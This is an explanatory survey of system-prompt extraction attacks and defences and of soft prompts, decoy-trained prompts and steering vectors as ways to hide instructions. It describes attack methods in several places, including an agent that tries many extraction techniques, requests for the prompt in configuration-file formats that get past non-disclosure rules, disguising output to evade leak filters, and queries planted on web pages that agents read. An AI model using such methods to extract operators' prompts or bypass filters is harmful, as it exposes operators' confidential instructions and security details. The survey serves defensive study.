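# Soft prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuned instructions as alternatives to text system prompts

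## Why can a written system prompt be extracted?

A system prompt is text that a company (the operator) places before a conversation to tell a large language model its task, its tone and the rules it must follow. Users normally don't see it. Operators often rent a model that their competitors can rent too, so much of what distinguishes their product is in the prompt, and they tend to treat it as confidential. Users have nonetheless been getting models to reveal their prompts since the early chatbots. Security researchers use the term prompt extraction for recovering a hidden prompt, either word for word or in meaning.

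Instead of writing a system prompt, an operator can get similar behaviour from learned vectors at the model's input, vectors added to its internal computation, or further training. None of these methods leaves written instructions for the model to repeat, but whether they keep the instructions secret any better depends on why written prompts can be extracted.

Operators want to protect some parts of a system prompt as trade secrets. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) observed that anyone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the product, and that marketplaces already sold prompts. Other parts matter for security. A prompt may describe the tools that an agent (a model that acts on its own, for instance by running code) can call, and *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu,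 Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) mentions credentials for outside services and secret tokens for detecting attacks. A prompt may also contain the model's rules for refusing requests. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows detailed answers in an educational context, which an attacker who has read the rule can falsely claim.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports tests of applications on several commercial platforms. On each platform, more than 80% of those tested leaked content from their prompts. Workflow details appeared in 5.1% of cases, a developer's personal data in 2.9%, and proprietary rules against attacks on the underlying model in 0.8%. Filtering rules are thus rare in ordinary applications, though Zheng and colleagues found some in the prompts of widely used assistants.

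### From an instruction to a reply

Suppose the operator writes "Reply with a pirate accent". A tokenizer splits the sentence into perhaps five tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a large table that holds one for every token in the vocabulary. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The user's question goes through the same lookup, and its embeddings follow those of the prompt in a single sequence.

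The row then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that Llama model. At each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted mix of information from itself and the positions before it. A second operation transforms the result at each position separately. The model adds the results of both operations to the position's existing vector and passes the sum to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Attention allows the word "pirate" to affect the answer. After the model has processed a question about the weather, the vector at the last position carries information from that word as well as from the question.

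From that last vector the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With the instruction in place, "Arr" may be a likely opening. Without it, "Arr" is a very unlikely one. The model picks a token, appends it to the row and begins again. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the whole process as one formula, with s for the system prompt, q for the user's query and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the response:

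P(r₁, …, r_T | s, q) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | s, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The probability of each word in the answer is conditioned on the prompt s, so the prompt affects the thousandth word as well as the first.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout this process. They are the numbers set by training, and they fill the embedding table and determine what each layer does. An operator who wants the model to talk like a pirate without writing the sentence can therefore intervene in the input, the activations or the weights. A soft prompt replaces the five input embeddings with learned vectors that need not match any token. A steering vector is added to the activations at one or more layers and pushes the computation towards pirate talk. Further training can produce a fine-tuned instruction, so that the model talks like a pirate with no prompt at all. This training may change the weights themselves or only a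 LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices attached to them.

### Why a model that can use its prompt can repeat it

To follow a system prompt, a model has to draw on the prompt's tokens as it generates its answer, and the architecture lets it use their exact wording as well as their gist. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply, including one that repeats the prompt, and a request to quote or translate earlier text can make such a reply very likely. Models are good at these requests because ordinary tasks, such as editing a user's letter, require the same skill.

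Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, examined how a model copies its prompt into its output. Each layer of the model runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads. The researchers measured how strongly each head linked a token in the prompt to the same token in the output, in three cases where the model had reproduced its prompt exactly and three where it had failed. In the successful cases, about eight to ten heads showed unusually strong links. These were mostly the same heads across prompts, which suggests a general copying ability that a suitable query activates. But the study covered only six cases, and it left for later work the test of whether disabling those heads stops the copying.

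They also found that larger models leaked more, and that models more readily leaked prompts they found predictable, such as text they might have written themselves. Longer prompts were harder to recover in full, but fragments were easy to extract. From prompts averaging 663 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost always reproduced at least one run of twelve tokens. At lengths where the model hardly ever reproduced ordinary instructions in full, it could still reproduce some tool descriptions in a structured data format exactly, so operators can't rely on length to protect tool details.

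Several of the models that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito attacked receive special markers that show where the system prompt ends, but the markers did little to prevent extraction. Even when a model can tell the operator's words from the user's, it can still read the system prompt and repeat it.

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) states that a prompt can be perfectly secret only if the model never receives it, in which case it has no effect. Anyone who sees the model reply in a pirate accent has already learned something about the instruction behind it, and some attacks work entirely by inference from ordinary replies like this. The practical question is how much an attacker can learn beyond the accent.

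### Extraction, injection and access

Extraction reveals the system prompt, whereas prompt injection uses text from a user or a document to try to override the operator's instructions. Getting the pirate bot to print its instruction is extraction, while a web page that gets it to drop the accent and forward somebody's email is injection, even if the page's author never learns what the prompt said. The two overlap in practice because an attacker may use an injected command to make the model leak its prompt, so Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito treat extraction as a special case of injection. But *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at one does not establish success at the other. A model can disclose its prompt while following every instruction in it, if it treats the request as a harmless formatting task.

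An attacker's options also depend on access. With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and see outputs. Nearly all the studies here assume this, since it is the access a customer has. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito further limited their attacker to roughly a hundred queries. White-box access also lets an attacker read the model's weights and activations, along with any vectors supplied to it. Someone who can inspect the model's inputs can just read a text prompt, so the white-box case is mainly of interest when the instruction is not text.

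### What counts as a leak

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito gave two definitions that later work still uses. An attack achieves an exact match if every sentence of the true prompt appears verbatim in the attacker's guess. This is strict, since one changed capital letter spoils it. An approximate match requires only that

length of LCS(prompt, guess) ÷ length of prompt ≥ 0.9

where LCS is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. In other words, at least 90% of the prompt has leaked.

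Neither measure gives credit for a good paraphrase, so many researchers compare meanings instead. A separate embedding model turns each whole text into a single vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the similarity score, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Das and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or higher as a success. These scores need a baseline, but researchers do not always provide one. When Jiang and colleagues ran extraction queries against a Llama model that had no system prompt, its replies still scored 73 out of 100 for similarity to the prompt it had never seen, compared with 91 when the prompt was present and undefended. On that scale, a score of around 73 or lower does not show that an attacker has extracted anything. Baselines differ between embedding models, but a score of 0.7 reported without one is weak evidence of extraction.

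Word overlap can be a misleading measure of whether an attacker has recovered a prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A "recovered" version that tells the agent to refuse all of this scores 84 out of 100 on a standard overlap measure because most of the words are the same, while a version that describes the task correctly in different words and a different format scores 27. The paper therefore also measures the share of structural keywords, such as tool names, domain terms and constraints, that the attacker recovered. Another approach is to test behaviour instead of wording. Under the loosest definition in Liang and colleagues' paper, a guess succeeds if the model performs the prompt's task about as well with the guess as with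 the original.

### What attackers have recovered

In 2023, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito sent up to 105 fixed queries, most of them paraphrases of five handwritten ones, to 11 models whose prompts they knew. They recovered approximate matches for 68% of prompts from the most resistant model, 95% from the least resistant and 86% from GPT-4. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. The attacker could also tell real prompts from invented ones, because different queries tend to produce matching text only when the prompt is real. The prompts were short, though, and the models had no instruction to keep them secret.

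By January 2026 the attacker could be another AI agent. Zheng and colleagues built one, JustAsk, that chooses among 28 hand-designed techniques, ranging from single questions to long conversations, and learns which ones work on a given target. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed with a score of at least 0.7, which doesn't establish that the recovered prompt was accurate. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules, while 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model might well produce from its training without any system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training data.

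JustAsk's checks against known prompts are more convincing. xAI publishes the prompt of its Grok model, and the version JustAsk extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to it. JustAsk reached 0.94 for a component of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose prompt other people had recovered by reverse-engineering the software. A plain request was enough to extract Claude Code's main prompt, which is nearly 7,000 tokens long. Another test used a planted prompt on four models. An older attack, which replays a catalogue of handwritten queries, scored 0.95 against the easiest model and 0.70 against the hardest, where JustAsk scored 0.73.

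Li and colleagues (2026) examined that decline in older attacks. Since 2023, prompts have grown from a sentence or two of role-play into long documents with tool definitions, branching logic and safety rules. Services now also often show the user only a final answer or action and hide the reasoning and tool calls. Li and colleagues assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and ran an older attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Recovery fell gradually as the prompts grew more complex, and fell again when a script removed everything but the final answer from the output.

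The paper's own attack, ExtraHerO, makes up part of this loss. It starts from a template of the usual sections of an agent's prompt (role, workflow, output format, tools and constraints) and recovers them one at a time, using what it has already recovered to guide its queries. After each reply, a helper model writes down what is still missing, and another uses those notes to write the next query. The attack stops when replies add nothing new and changes approach when the target seems to be inventing material. Across the 150 prompts, it recovered an average of 31% of structural keywords, against 20% for the best older method. The gap was wider on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. Older attacks recovered no keywords in 24 of 30 pairings of attack and agent, whereas ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent.

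Those numbers describe a partial leak, and they slightly overstate it because the keyword count does not penalise additions. In one example, ExtraHerO recovered every keyword of an inventory bot's prompt, including its functions and the rule for reordering stock, but also added duties concerning supplier reliability and regulatory compliance that the original never mentioned. An attacker without the original cannot tell the recovered content from the additions. All the tests targeted GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

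Li and colleagues also tested whether a stolen prompt helps with injection. Attacks on the chatbot succeeded 13% of the time without one and 77% of the time with ExtraHerO's reconstruction. This difference overstates how much the prompt helped, because the wording of the injected command also changed. Even the weakest reconstruction, which contained almost none of the right keywords, raised success to 41%, so the further rise to 77% is a fairer estimate of how much knowing the prompt helped.

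### Why instructions and filters protect only in part

The easiest defence is to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to disclose it, but results vary widely. Das and colleagues found that such a line cut the success of their three fixed attacks to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while Google's smaller Gemma 2 still leaked between 65% and 75% of prompts. On the four frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested in early 2026, a simple line reduced the similarity between the prompts JustAsk recovered and the originals by only 6.0%, and a long passage describing the known attack techniques reduced it by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simple line made the leak very slightly worse. A similar line worked better against ExtraHerO, reducing recovered keywords from 50% to 15%, though Li and colleagues had not designed the attack to get past any defence. In the study of real applications,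 about 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included defensive instructions. That figure doesn't count leaks that such instructions prevented, but it shows that they often fail.

An instruction not to disclose the prompt is only more text in the same sequence, which helps explain the spread in results. It shifts the probabilities of the next token but leaves the rest of the prompt as available to attention as before. The size of the shift depends on the model's training and on whether a request resembles what the instruction forbids. Sahu and colleagues exploited the second condition. They took 46 prompts that every model in their test protected against direct questions, then asked for the same content in other formats. Ciphers and symbol codes worked rather poorly. Configuration-file formats worked very well, and with one of them GPT-4.1-mini disclosed at least part of the prompt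 in 96% of cases. The model apparently responds to the request as a conversion task. Rewriting the prompts with explicit rules against transformed or partial disclosure reduced that figure to 63%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the same change reduced it from 61% to 4%. Wording clearly matters, but nobody can list every form a request might take.

A service can filter replies without relying on the model's judgement, by comparing each reply with the prompt and blocking any that overlap. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a strict filter that returned nothing if any five consecutive words matched, and it stopped every leak from their plain attack on GPT-4. They then told the model to disguise its output, for instance by putting a symbol between the words, and removed the disguise afterwards. Alpaca-7B, a small model, could not follow such instructions and leaked almost nothing. The largest Llama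 2 model could follow them and leaked between 68% and 80% of prompts, so the more capable model was harder to protect in this test. Filters that compare meaning can also miss leaks. Jiang and colleagues tested one built on an embedding model trained mainly on English, and it could miss a prompt written out in French.

Blocking replies also gives information away. In another of Jiang and colleagues' tests, a system prompt limited emails to 100 words, and the service returned nothing whenever it detected a leak. The attacker asked the model to repeat a series of guesses at the limit. The service returned the wrong guesses but blocked those near the true number, which let the attacker infer the limit. Their remedy, PromptKeeper, tests statistically whether a reply depends on the prompt. If it seems to, PromptKeeper generates a new reply from a harmless dummy prompt, so the user sees no refusal.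 Under direct attack, this kept a Llama model's leakage at about the level of a model with no prompt. However, the replacement reply ignores the operator's real instructions, and the method requires the probabilities of the generated tokens, which an operator renting a closed model may not get. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

A filter can also be placed in front of the model. Queries that are part of an attack can look harmless individually, so Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, links similar queries within a session and classifies the pattern they form. It caught between 91% and 100% of attacks while wrongly flagging at most 3.4% of ordinary traffic, and it held verbatim leakage to 1% or less against two attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Nayan and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of secrecy. They also exclude attackers who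 spread their queries over several accounts, and attacks that arrive through documents or tools. ExtraHerO used an attack of this last kind on its six agents, displaying its queries on a web page that the agent was reading.

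## How does a soft prompt replace a written instruction?

Researchers first trained soft prompts to save storage. Adapting a language model to a task such as summarising news usually meant retraining all its weights, so each task needed its own full copy of the model. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept the weights fixed and trained a short prefix instead. A prefix acts like a few extra tokens at the start of the input, except that training sets its activations directly at every layer. For a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights, a prefix of about 250,000 numbers did roughly as well as full retraining at turning tables of data into sentences.

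*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, a simpler method that trains vectors only at the input. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct answers in a labelled dataset more probable. On a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning did worse than retraining the model when models were small, but the gap closed at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results.

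Li and Liang explain that learned vectors might do better than words because they can express more. The model converts every text prompt into a series of embeddings, so a series of learned vectors of the same length can do anything the text can. It can also do things that no text can, because most vectors match no token. A prefix can do even more, since it also sets activations in the later layers. On GPT-2, ten input vectors scored 62 out of 100 for word overlap with reference sentences, compared with 70 for the full prefix.

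An operator who wants to hide a system prompt may have no dataset of correct answers, but does have a written instruction that already works, the source prompt. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) trained soft prompts to imitate a fixed text, and believed they were the first to do so. Their goal was to shorten prompts, but the methods for hiding a prompt use the same idea.

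### Training the vectors to imitate a prompt

In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts to imitate written instructions, such as "Reply with a pirate accent", so that the instructions could be kept secret. They started with the embeddings of ten random tokens, though the number of vectors need not match the length of the instruction. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the soft prompt has 40,960. Training changes only these numbers and leaves the model's weights as they are.

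The model first answers a set of ordinary questions with the written instruction in place. Its replies become the targets, so nobody has to write correct answers. The model then processes the same questions with the ten vectors in place of the instruction. At each position in a reply, the two runs give two sets of probabilities for the next token, and a loss measures how far apart they are. The loss that Pape and colleagues use has two terms, cross-entropy (CE) and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

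loss = CE + KL

CE = −log q(y)

KL = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability of token v with the written instruction, q(v) is its probability with the soft prompt, and y is the token that appears in the target reply. Cross-entropy is low when the soft prompt makes that one token likely. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens and is zero only if p and q are identical. The full loss adds up these values over the compared positions and all the questions.

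Suppose that after a question about the weather, the model with the written instruction gives "Arr" a probability of 0.8, "The" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. With the random vectors instead, it might give them 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39. If the target reply begins with "Arr", the cross-entropy is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the KL divergence is about 3.2 if we treat "everything else" as a single token. If training moves the three probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the cross-entropy falls to 0.36 and the KL divergence to 0.03. Cross-entropy would keep falling until "Arr" reached a probability of 1, but KL divergence is lowest when "Arr" is at 0.8. The KL term therefore limits how far training can push the model towards one set of sampled replies.

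To lower the loss, training uses gradient descent. Software computes how much the loss would change if each of the 40,960 numbers rose very slightly, and then moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

e ← e − α · ∂loss/∂e

where e is one of the numbers and α sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats with the updated vectors. Computing these derivatives means tracing the effect of each input number through every layer to the output, so whoever trains a soft prompt needs white-box access to the model.

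Pape and colleagues compared only the first 15 tokens of each reply, five at a time. Those tokens are enough to establish an accent, but a rule about how to end a long answer would hardly affect the loss, because the ending comes after them.

### How closely the replies match

For their main test, Pape and colleagues used 800 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions. They trained on 640 and tested on the other 160. Each source prompt combined a task, such as answering questions directly, with one of seven styles, including the pirate, a robot and David Attenborough narrating a documentary. They ran similar tests on another set of questions and on two summarising tasks.

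They then measured how similar the soft prompt's replies were to replies generated with the source prompt. As controls, they also scored replies from the same model with no system prompt and replies from a second run with the source prompt. They needed the second run because a model that picks tokens at random never gives quite the same reply twice. The table shows two of their eight measures. BLEU measures shared short sequences of words on a scale up to 100, and cosine similarity compares meaning.

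| Test | Measure | No prompt | Soft prompt | Source prompt, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, task and style | BLEU | 18.1 | 40.3 | 37.1 |
| | Cosine | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA, task only | BLEU | 41.9 | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| | Cosine | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| News summaries, task and style | BLEU | 13.8 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| | Cosine | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Leaked custom GPT | BLEU | 28.1 | 40.4 | 36.3 |
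| | Cosine | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The soft prompt clearly reproduces the style. When asked why Scotland is part of England, the model with no prompt gave a plain correction. With the soft prompt, it gave the same correction but began "Arrr, ye be askin' a mighty question, matey!" The task-only rows are less informative, since a model will answer a question even without an instruction to do so.

Oddly, the soft prompt scores higher than the source prompt does against itself. Pape and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, or that soft prompts may give more consistent replies. The way they chose the scores may also contribute. In their experiments with scrambled text, they checked results on the test questions after every round of training and kept the best value for each measure. The soft prompt experiments seem to follow the same procedure, which would favour the trained prompt over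 a control that was scored only once. It is safer to conclude that the soft prompt does about as well as the text. A LoRA adapter trained on the same replies also did about as well.

The last row of the table comes from a case study of a real prompt. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions, many of which have leaked. Pape and colleagues took the leaked prompt of Manga Miko, a custom GPT that plays an affectionate anime girlfriend, and trained a soft prompt to replace it on Llama, using the TruthfulQA questions. When asked what it means to be born under Saturn, the model produced answers with much the same giggles and winks under the written prompt and the soft prompt. Pape and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can handle long and complex prompts. But the Manga Miko prompt is only four sentences long, and nearly all of it describes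 a personality. It includes no tools, workflow or rules for refusing requests.

Rules that apply only in certain situations are harder to transfer, because the loss depends only on the model's replies to the training questions. A rule against giving legal advice changes no reply in a set of trivia questions, so training on them would not transfer it. Doubling the number of samples from the second question set made almost no difference to the scores, but more questions of the same kind would not help with a rule that applies to none of them. The operator has to know which situations matter and include questions about them.

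### Training in a decoy

Imitation leaves open what happens when a user asks for the instructions. A model that behaves just as if it had received "Reply with a pirate accent" might also say that this is what it received. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, therefore trained the vectors for two goals at once:

loss = average over Q of CE(reply to Q with source prompt, reply to Q with soft prompt) + CE(reply to Q′ with soft prompt and P′, decoy)

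The first term trains the vectors to imitate the source prompt's effect on ordinary queries Q, this time with cross-entropy alone. The second trains them to make the model answer a single request for the system's instructions, Q′, with a decoy sentence, "Stop stealing the prompts!" The model's weights stay fixed here too, so only the vectors are trained. They work like the source prompt on ordinary queries but lead the model to recite the decoy when someone asks for its instructions.

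The extra text P′ tells the model to repeat the instructions above it if the user asks. Zhuang and colleagues needed it because a model may otherwise stay in character and answer Q′ like a pirate, without trying to repeat anything. The operator removes P′ after training. Zhuang and colleagues also considered training the reply to Q′ to differ from the source prompt, but a reply can differ in every token and still have the same meaning, a problem that a fixed decoy avoids.

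They tested the method on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each model received 88 source prompts, for a total of 264 configurations. Eight of the prompts explain how to solve mathematical word problems, twenty assign a role, and sixty define one of three classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The classification tasks are the most demanding test of whether the soft prompt preserves the instruction, because the user supplies only the text to classify and only the prompt specifies the task.

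The main result is a utility ratio, which is performance with the soft prompt divided by performance with the source prompt. Across the fifteen pairings of model and task, the ratio ranged from 0.93, for Phi on the grammar task, to 1.01. The small model lost slightly more than the others, and the decoy accounts for some of that loss. The average ratio was 0.98 for the full method and 0.99 without the second term, but the full method leaked less in extraction tests.

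Training takes few examples. The main experiments used 100 queries for each prompt, with a fifth held back to choose the best version. Zhuang and colleagues also tried 5, 25 and 50 queries on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Utility was high with five and became higher and more consistent as the number grew. High utility from so few examples seems plausible for a classification task, where every query calls for the same behaviour.

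A soft prompt can be a poor substitute for a written one in agent tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a model has to plan many steps to find an object, clean or cool it, and put it in the right place. Even with the source prompt, which contained two worked examples, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama could do this. Zhuang and colleagues replaced the prompt with 16 vectors and trained them on individual steps from successful runs. With 100 steps, the utility ratio was 0.78 for cleaning, 0.35 for cooling and 0.50 for examining objects. For examining, the written prompt without its worked examples did better, at 0.57. With 400 steps, the soft prompt's ratios rose to 1.00, 0.85 and 0.78.

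Another test used the most popular assistant on HuggingChat, a service that hosts chatbots built on open models. Its prompt tells the model how to build a web address that generates an image, and the researchers added a fictitious company's commercial strategy to it. The utility ratio was 1.00. As with the twenty role prompts, this ratio measures how similar the replies are in meaning, so a web address with one wrong character would barely lower it.

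### Why scrambled text failed

A text replacement would be more convenient for operators, because a string of tokens with the right effect would work through any ordinary interface, including those of closed models, even if it looked like nonsense. Pape and colleagues tried this before turning to soft prompts. They used the same loss, but tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them by small amounts. Instead, they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm first developed to attack models. It uses the gradient to list token swaps likely to lower the loss, tries a number of them and keeps the best.

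The strings worked fairly well. On TruthfulQA with task and style, replies generated with them had a BLEU score of 33.0, compared with 18.1 for no prompt and 37.1 for a second run of the source prompt. But the strings still revealed the instructions they replaced. The one for the pirate prompt contained the words "Speak pirate tone", and the one for the robot prompt contained "Use robotic behavior". For the style prompts, the average similarity in meaning between the string and the source prompt was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for a random string.

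Pape and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalized readable strings. The strings became harder to read, and the replies they produced also became less like the originals on every measure. Each token has a meaning the model learned in training, and the tokens that push it towards pirate talk are mostly words related to pirates. A soft prompt is not restricted in this way because its vectors can take values that no token has.

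Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) independently searched for such strings in *Prompts have evil twins* and got similar results. For each of 100 source prompts, they generated 100 replies and looked for the string of tokens that made those replies most probable. They also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the replies. Measured by KL divergence, the garbled strings usually came closer to the source prompt's effect than GPT-4's fluent guesses did. For "Describe the star formation process", the divergence was 4.4 for the string and 16.3 for the guess. Some strings still contained readable phrases related to the prompt, such as "of stars" in this one and "aerate soil" in one for a prompt about ways to aerate soil.

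These examples are weaker evidence than Pape and colleagues' that the words are necessary. Melamed and colleagues got their best strings by starting the search from GPT-4's readable guess, so some words may be left over from that guess. Pape and colleagues' search started from random tokens and still produced the word "pirate".

Melamed and colleagues also found that the strings work on other models. They took 100 strings optimised on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 grade other models' replies to them. Google's Gemini Pro got the top grade for 75 strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. This is convenient, but it is also a drawback for an operator who wants secrecy, because the string is ordinary input text that the model can repeat like any other prompt, and a competitor who obtains it could use it without understanding it.

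### Practical limits

A soft prompt requires a way to feed vectors into the model. Operators who run an open model can do this easily, because much of the standard software accepts embeddings as well as tokens. Operators who rent a closed model usually can't, because the interface takes only text. They also lack the weights needed to train a soft prompt. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could train soft prompts for their customers, much as OpenAI has offered fine-tuning without releasing its weights.

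The vectors are also specific to the model they were trained on. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, its layers will respond to the same numbers differently. Pape and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a thief could not easily use stolen vectors with another model. But the operator has to retrain every soft prompt whenever the model changes.

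Changing the instruction also requires retraining, whereas an operator can correct a wrong opening time in a written prompt in seconds. Zhuang and colleagues needed 5 to 8 minutes to train a soft prompt for the smallest model and 48 to 67 minutes for the largest, using 25 queries and a single high-end graphics processor. They advise developers to finish the text before converting it. Adding an instruction is easier, because it can be written as text after the soft prompt. When they added one telling the model to answer "blue" if asked for its favourite colour, all three models obeyed it with all twenty role prompts and performed their roles about as well as before. An operator can therefore keep the parts that change often as text, provided they aren't secret.

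Length is the least settled of these limits. Most of the prompts Pape and colleagues converted were one to four sentences long, whereas the prompts of current agents run to thousands of tokens. Wingate and colleagues found that compression loses detail before it loses the general subject. When they compressed a passage about a couple who run a bakery in Paris into fewer vectors, GPT-2's answers about specific facts deteriorated more than its answers about recurring themes. GPT-2 is small and old, and later results are better. Zhuang and colleagues replaced an 834-token prompt of worked mathematics examples with 16 vectors and kept nearly all the accuracy.

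Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, compressed a prompt into one vector. On four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the vector preserved on average about 99% of the original prompt's performance at role-play and mathematics. The prompts were roughly 340 and 1,600 tokens long, and training took 100 to 180 queries. In a separate test, a single vector replaced about 3,000 tokens of mostly sample dialogues, and the model predicted further dialogue well.

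A single vector trained only to match the output probabilities that the source prompt produces was less effective than the prompt itself. On the role-play task, GPT-4o compared each reply with a reference answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 94.5% of these comparisons with the source prompt, 71.8% with the vector and 38.8% with neither. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, such a vector did worse than no prompt at all. Dong and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding a second training task. They first trained a separate vector that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it. They then trained the vector that replaces the prompt so that, when the repeat vector follows it, the model writes out the entire source prompt. With both training tasks, Qwen3 won 92.9% of the comparisons.

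This way of preserving a long prompt is troubling for an operator who wants to keep the prompt secret. Dong and colleagues wanted to save computation, and they discard the repeat vector after training, so ordinary users never have access to it. But the compressed vector still holds enough information for the model to reconstruct the text, and anyone with white-box access could train their own repeat vector. Pape and colleagues' method and ProxyPrompt avoid that kind of training, but neither has been shown to preserve a prompt with thousands of tokens of separate rules and tool definitions. Dong and colleagues' long prompts were mostly worked examples and sample dialogue, where losing one detail matters much less than in a list of rules.

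## How does a steering vector work, and how much instruction can it carry?

A soft prompt adds extra positions to the model's input. A steering vector adds none. Instead, the software that runs the model changes the activations that the existing text produces, partway through the stack of layers:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and one position, v is the steering vector, which has the same length as h, and α is a number that sets the strength of the steering. A steering vector therefore has as many numbers as one vector of a soft prompt. The later layers process the changed activation like any other.

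Anyone steering a model has to choose the vector's layer, positions and strength. Middle layers usually work best. A vector added at the last layer can only change the scores for the next token, while one added earlier affects more of the model's computation. The software can add the vector at every position or only at some. Strength involves a trade-off. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that replies became less relevant to the user's request as the strength, α, rose. In earlier layers, even the desired trait faded once α was too high. The best α differs between vectors, so most methods search for it by trial and error.

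### Subtracting averages

The simplest way to obtain v is to compare activations with and without a trait. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an early version from 2023 that used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later versions average over many examples:

v = average of h with the trait − average of h without it

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two pirate replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two plain replies to the same questions give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and v is the difference between them, (3, 1). If a new question produces the activation (1, 2), adding v with α = 1 moves it to (4, 3), close to the pirate examples. Using α = 10 moves it to (31, 12), far from anything the later layers normally receive, and the model may well produce nonsense.

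Both groups should answer the same questions, so that the subject matter largely cancels out and v mostly represents the accent. If all the pirate replies were about ships and all the plain ones about cooking, v would also push the model towards talking about ships.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles in this way in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. For each style, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to use it and instructions to avoid it. The model they wanted to steer then answered general questions under both sets of instructions, and they subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. An operator could make a vector from a line of a system prompt in the same way.

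### Training the vector directly

The vector v can also be trained directly, which, unlike subtraction, checks whether adding v changes the replies. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in v while the model's weights stay fixed, as with a soft prompt. The simplest objective is to raise the probability of a set of example replies that show the trait.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced an objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example consists of a request and two replies, an ordinary one and one that contains the desired concept. When the vector is present, the concept reply should be the more probable of the two. When the software instead removes v's direction from the activations, the ordinary reply should be. The loss is

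loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ is the log-probability of the concept reply minus that of the ordinary reply, with the vector added. Δ⁻ is the log-probability of the ordinary reply minus that of the concept reply, with the direction removed. Both use per-token averages, so length gives neither reply an advantage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, which makes the loss high when a difference is negative and close to zero when it is large and positive. If training raises Δ⁺ from −2 to 2, the first term falls from 2.13 to 0.13.

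RePS also gives extra weight to the reply it promotes if the unsteered model assigns that reply a low probability. An earlier objective, BiPO, kept the steered model's probabilities close to the original model's, which makes it harder to train odd behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS training also varies α at random so that the vector works at a range of strengths.

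### Steering only while the model reads the prompt

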